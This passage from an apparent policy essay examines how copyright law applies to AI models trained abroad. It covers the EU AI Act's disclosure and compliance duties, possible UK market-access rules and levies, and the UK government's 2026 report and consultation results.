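A single country's copyright law covers the whole project only if all the copying happens in that country. If a developer downloads pictures in Singapore and sends the dataset to Virginia for training, American law applies to the copies made in Virginia.

### What decides the place of training

Some evidence suggests that copyright affects where people analyse data. Handke, Guibault and Vallbé (2021), in *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research*, found that, across countries, data mining made up a smaller share of research where academics needed the copyright owner's consent. But the finding doesn't transfer easily to commercial training, because a company can rent computers on another continent, while academics mostly work where their university is.

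Stable Diffusion is weak evidence that copyright drives the choice of where to train. By the time Stability obtained its American cluster, in November 2021 according to Mostaque, Japan and Singapore had express copyright exceptions, whereas in America the company had an uncertain defence and risked statutory damages. Amazon had data centres in Tokyo and Singapore, so a company that cared only about copyright would probably have looked there first.

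The supply of computers seems to explain better than copyright law why so much training happens in America. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China about 15%. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI computers, but the gap is large. A favourable copyright law can do little without computers. When Singapore's copyright exception came into force in November 2021, the government was still holding back new data centres because of the land and electricity they use.

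Energy prices matter little for a model of this size. The information page for the first version gives about 150,000 processor-hours of training. At 250 watts per processor, that is 37,500 kilowatt-hours, which would have cost about £10,000 at the British industrial price of roughly 26p in 2023. American industrial electricity cost about a quarter as much, but the saving would have been tiny compared with the $600,000 that Mostaque gave as the price of the computing. The price and supply of electricity matter much more for today's largest models, which need whole data centres for months.

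Staff don't have to live near the computers either, as the German researchers' work on Stable Diffusion showed. This makes training cheap to move, so a fairly small legal risk could persuade a company to avoid a country it had no other strong reason to choose. Copyright is therefore more likely to explain why a developer avoids Britain than why it picks America. A more permissive British law would remove that reason, but developers would still need enough computers and affordable electricity in Britain.

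## Laws that would apply wherever a model is trained

The UK could respond to training abroad by relaxing its copyright law. It could also write rules that apply to any model sold or used in Britain, wherever it was trained. Governments already regulate medicines, electronics and cars this way. A British regulator has no power over a car factory in Osaka, but the factory's cars must meet British safety rules to be sold in Britain.

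Lawyers call this a market-access rule. Applied to AI, it could take several forms:

| Design | What a developer that trained abroad would have to do | Would it cover hosted services? | Who would enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Publish information about its training data | Yes, if the law covers services as well as downloads | A regulator |
| Compliance duty | Follow the home country's copyright rules when training | Yes, on the same condition | A regulator |
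| Wider import rule | Get licences for the works it used before anyone imports the model | No, unless the law also changed what counts as an import | Copyright owners, in court |
| Payment scheme | Pay copyright owners through a central body | Yes, if the charge is on local revenue | The body that collects the money |

### Disclosing the training data

A disclosure requirement is the least demanding of these laws, and the European Union and California already have one. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of their training material that is detailed enough to help copyright owners enforce their rights.

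The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the template that the EU's AI Office published for these summaries in July 2025. A provider must give the type and size of its training data, name the main public datasets, identify its web crawlers (the programs that collect pages automatically) and describe how it handled opt-outs. It does not have to list individual works or reveal trade secrets. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a high-level summary of the datasets, including whether they contain copyright material.

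Photographers would have learned most from a rule like the EU's about Stability's XL models, because the information pages for those models did not explain how the company had trained them. But disclosure does not make training unlawful, so a British photographer who learned from a summary required by such a rule that a developer had used her pictures for training in Virginia would still have no UK claim over the training. She could use the information to ask for a licence or to sue in America.

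More than 90% of respondents to a UK consultation on copyright and AI agreed that developers should disclose their sources, but they disagreed about how much detail to require. The News Media Association, which represents newspapers, wanted file names and digital identifiers for individual works. Developers replied that most works have no reliable ownership data, that one web page can contain several works with different owners, and that they do not use everything they collect. The Startup Coalition said small companies would have to check much of this by hand.

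Some respondents suggested a compromise in which developers would publish a list of datasets and answer requests about particular works privately. That seems practical for photographs, because a developer could search its dataset for a matching picture. But it would have to keep the dataset, or at least a record of its contents, for as long as people might ask.

### The EU's compliance duty

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU AI Act also requires the same providers to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs. EU law allows commercial data mining of works that the developer can lawfully access, unless the copyright owner has opted out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable.

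Article 53 does not mention where training takes place, but Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, does cover training abroad. It states that every provider placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the copyright duty, wherever the training copies were made. The stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under lower copyright standards elsewhere.

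Under the Act, a provider can place a model on the EU market by offering it for download or by giving customers access over the internet. The difference between the two was important in the London case, but it does not affect whether the Act applies. Developers that release their weights under open-source licences are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but not from its copyright duties.

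The duties began to apply in August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act does not give photographers their own claim for damages.

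Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its copyright chapter includes commitments to obey website instructions that tell crawlers to stay away and not to bypass paywalls. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the duties in Article 53 still apply to the company.

Some models are too small for the Act's copyright duties. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than about 10²³ calculations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 processor-hours, on processors with a maximum speed of 312 trillion calculations per second:

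150,000 × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²³

Training rarely runs at even half the maximum speed, so the real figure was probably below the threshold. The threshold is only a guide, but the Act might not help a photographer with a complaint about a model of that size.

Critics object that recital 106 of the EU AI Act extends EU copyright law to countries where it has no force. EU copyright law does not apply when a developer copies a photograph in Virginia, so a policy of complying with that law should not have to cover the copy. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot add a duty to it.

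The usual reply is that Article 53 of the EU AI Act regulates access to the European market and does not extend the territorial reach of copyright. A provider that ignores opt-outs when training a model in Virginia does not infringe EU copyright, so a European photographer cannot sue it under EU law for that training. It risks a fine because it offers the model in Europe. If it stayed out of the European market, it could train in Virginia under American law alone.

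This answers the complaint about copyright jurisdiction fairly well, but not the one about the wording of Article 53. On the wording, the Commission's best argument is that the article specifically requires providers to respect opt-outs, a requirement that would achieve little if providers could avoid it by renting computers in another country. A provider that challenged a fine could still ask the EU courts to read the article more narrowly.

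In practice, the rule affects what companies do outside Europe. Training a separate model for each market would be very expensive, so a company that wants to sell in Europe has a strong reason to follow European opt-outs everywhere.

### A British version would ask for more

Britain could copy the structure of Article 53(1)(c), but its rule would be much stricter than the EU's because UK law has no exception for commercial data mining. A developer that had to train as if it were in Britain would need a licence for nearly every copyright work in its dataset, unless the exception for temporary copies turned out to cover the training. For a model trained on billions of web pages or pictures, the developer would need licences from millions of owners, many of whom it could not identify.

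Parliament could get a similar result by widening the import rule. It could amend section 27 so that a model counts as an infringing copy if its developer used unlicensed copies to train it, even if the weights contain none of them. This would write Getty's argument on appeal into the Act. Copyright owners would bring the claims themselves, so no regulator would be needed, but they would have to pay for the litigation.

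An import rule would also put more of the risk on British businesses that download models, whereas under a compliance duty the regulator would mostly deal with the company that made the model.

A payment scheme lets developers use the works but makes them pay. India's government published a proposal for one in December 2025. Developers would get a compulsory licence to train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and would pay royalties once they commercialised the system. A government agency would collect the royalties and pass them to the societies that represent copyright owners. In Britain, academics at Bournemouth University have suggested a levy on AI systems, and Nicola Searle of Goldsmiths has suggested that a levy could come from advertising, subscriptions or retail prices.

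A charge on British subscriptions to AI models would be the same whether the developer trained the model in the UK or abroad, and nobody would have to prove where the copying took place. But it would raise little from models that people can download for free, such as Stable Diffusion.

The payments could also be tiny. Suppose a levy raised £1 million from an image generator trained on the whole LAION list, and the collecting body divided it equally among the 5.85 billion entries. Getty's 12.3 million items would earn:

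£1,000,000 × 12.3 million ÷ 5.85 billion ≈ £2,100

A photographer with 35,000 pictures on the list would get about £6. The body could pay more for the most valuable works, but someone would have to decide which those were.

Copyright owners would lose the right to refuse, and those with the most valuable works would probably earn less than they could by negotiating. HarperCollins reportedly agreed a deal with Microsoft that pays authors $2,500 for each book. The BPI told the UK consultation that collective licences earn only a fraction of what record companies get from direct deals. The government also objected that the two sides would struggle to agree on a fair rate.

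### What the UK has done so far

The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and offered four options. Option 0 was to leave the law unchanged. Option 1 was to strengthen copyright so that developers needed licences in all cases. Option 2 was a broad exception for data mining, and option 3, which the government preferred, was an exception with an opt-out, as in the EU. The government also asked about models trained abroad and said it would consider a "level playing field" between them and models trained in Britain, but it made no specific proposal.

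While ministers were considering the responses, the House of Lords tried to settle the matter in the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer, led the campaign. In January 2025 the Lords voted for amendments that would have made operators of general-purpose models and web crawlers with links to the UK comply with UK copyright law wherever the training took place, with transparency rules to support that duty. The House of Commons removed the amendments. The Lords then sent back several narrower versions focused on transparency, which the Commons also rejected.

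As a compromise, section 136 of the Act required the government to publish a report within nine months on the use of copyright works in developing AI systems. The report had to cover transparency, licensing and enforcement, and to deal with systems developed both inside and outside the UK. Section 135 required an economic assessment of the four options. Parliament passed the Act on 19 June 2025 (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). The government published a short statement that December, *Copyright and artificial intelligence progress report* (UK Government, 2025). It then published the report and the assessment on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed.

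The consultation had attracted 11,520 responses. Eighty-one per cent chose option 1, 10% chose option 0 and 3% chose option 3. These figures show how strongly the creative industries felt, but they do not measure public opinion, because many people sent in or adapted template letters. Many supporters of option 1 also wanted to keep copyright law much as it was and add transparency rules to help them enforce it.

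The government gave up its preference for option 3, which, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026), the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected. It did not adopt option 1 in its place. On models trained abroad, the UK Government's report proposed no change to copyright law "at this time". It gave three main reasons:

- Developers might withdraw their models from Britain if they needed licences for training that had already taken place elsewhere.
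- The courts had not finished with Getty's case, and ministers thought the courts should decide how the existing law applies.
- Court rulings and new licensing deals in America and Europe might reduce the difference between countries without any British law.

The government also decided not to create a regulator for AI and copyright or give the job to an existing one. It said a market-access rule would probably need a regulator to work, so this decision makes such a rule less likely in the near future. On transparency, it planned to develop best practice with the industry and left open the possibility of legislation.

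The decision on foreign models is not fully settled. The report says that the law as interpreted in the Getty case will continue to apply, but Pinsent Masons pointed out that this interpretation is under appeal. If Getty won, the courts would have created something close to the wider import rule that ministers had just declined to propose, and the government would have to accept it or ask Parliament to reverse it.

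Little has changed since March. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which calls for a legal duty to disclose training data, passed 10,000 signatures in August, which obliged the government to reply. On 27 August it said it was still considering such a duty as part of a review of how creators can control their work online. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, asked on 13 October when that review would appear (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked which minister was now responsible for the subject, because a reorganisation of government departments had left this unclear.

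Ministers do not seem to object in principle to laws that apply to foreign AI companies. In October they proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let the government inspect and test the systems of AI companies anywhere in the world, as Elle Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. They hesitate over copyright mostly because of the economic cost.

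### Does training abroad undercut British licensing?

Copyright owners say developers have little reason to pay for British works if they can copy them abroad and sell the model here. The Publishers' Association told the consultation that offering such a model in the UK already infringes copyright. The High Court has since rejected that view for models that contain no copies. The News Media Association wanted the government to extend copyright law expressly to every generative model linked to the UK. The BPI made a similar point about offshore training when it intervened in Getty's appeal. Politicians have also taken up the music industry's case, including Keeley (2026) in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*.

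The UK Government's economic assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), supports part of this. Officials knew of no leading general-purpose model trained in a British data centre, so the UK's strict rules on copying hardly affect the companies with the most money to spend on licences. Those companies still pay for some licences, even though they train abroad. In 2024, content owners with British parent companies signed about 14 major licensing deals, and the buyers were four American AI companies.

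Most of these deals appear to cover material that developers could not collect from the open web, such as private archives. The copyright owners' argument is therefore much stronger for work that anyone can view online. A photographer who needs customers to find her pictures has less bargaining power than a newspaper that can put its archive behind a paywall. Getty, with its watermarked previews, is somewhere in between.

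Developers could probably afford to pay more than they do. The assessment puts worldwide revenue from AI training datasets at £2.2 billion in 2024, about 1% of the £197 billion invested in AI that year. But revenue is low partly because developers take so much material without paying, so the figure is not a measure of what licensing everything would cost.

Existing harm to the creative industries is harder to show. Their output grew by 60.3% between 2010 and 2024, compared with 24.3% for the whole economy. But this is poor evidence against the copyright owners' claims of harm, because most of the growth came before image generators existed. The official definition of the creative industries also includes software and computer services, which made up £62 billion of the £146 billion total in 2024, so the figures include some AI companies. Figures for photographers or illustrators alone would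 be more useful.

### Would developers keep their models out of Britain?

AI developers and their trade bodies warn that a strict rule would leave British users with fewer or older models. The IP Federation, which represents companies that rely on intellectual property, urged the government to make Britain a better place to train models rather than restrict foreign ones. Meta said that pressure to accept collective licences would make the UK "highly unattractive" to developers.

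The main example in the UK Government's assessment is Meta's decision in 2024 not to release a version of its Llama model in the EU because the company found European regulation unpredictable. This shows that a large company will exclude a rich market from a launch. It is weaker evidence about copyright, since Meta's dispute with European regulators at the time was about using personal data, and the AI Act's copyright duties did not yet apply. The assessment also says that nobody has withdrawn leading models in response to the EU's transparency rules.

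Surveys do not settle the question either. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body, surveyed 500 people in the British AI industry, and 83% said that a transparency requirement would probably delay new services. Most of the CCIA's members want an exception for data mining, and it had also lobbied over the assessment itself in *AI and Copyright* (2025), a briefing on how officials should approach it. A survey by another trade body found that nearly 60% of developers in the EU and UK had delayed launches because of regulation, but it is unclear how many of these delays were related to copyright. Among British businesses in general, only about 1% told the Office for National Statistics that legal risks related to copyright were stopping or delaying their use of AI.

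The largest figures in the debate come from the assessment, which estimates that adopting AI could add £55 billion to £140 billion to the British economy in 2030. They measure the total benefit of adoption, so they should not be used as the cost of a copyright rule. Britain would lose all of that benefit only if it lost nearly every useful model, including those whose developers were willing to comply. Officials did not put a monetary value on any of the four options because they thought the evidence was too uncertain.

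The risk that companies would leave the British market depends heavily on which rule Britain chose. A disclosure duty close to the EU's would add little work for companies that already publish the same summary in Europe, so they would have little reason to leave. The EU's experience is a much poorer guide to a rule that required licences for everything, because EU law does not require that. Britain also has less bargaining power, since its population is less than a sixth of the EU's. A company that would change its training methods to keep its European customers might not do so to keep its British ones.

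Small British companies could suffer even if the law exempted them. Many build products by fine-tuning a large foreign model, and if its developer withdrew it from the UK, they would have to find another or start again. This is probably the developers' best argument against such laws, and it applies equally to a compliance duty and a wider import rule. A payment scheme would harm these companies less, because a developer could keep its model on the market by paying, without tracing every copyright owner.

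The cost of any of these rules also depends on American law. If US courts decide that commercial training on unlicensed works is not fair use, developers will have to buy many more licences wherever they sell their models, and a British licensing rule would add less to their costs. If the courts decide it is fair use, a British rule would require companies to pay for something they could do free at home, and the threat to withdraw would be more believable.
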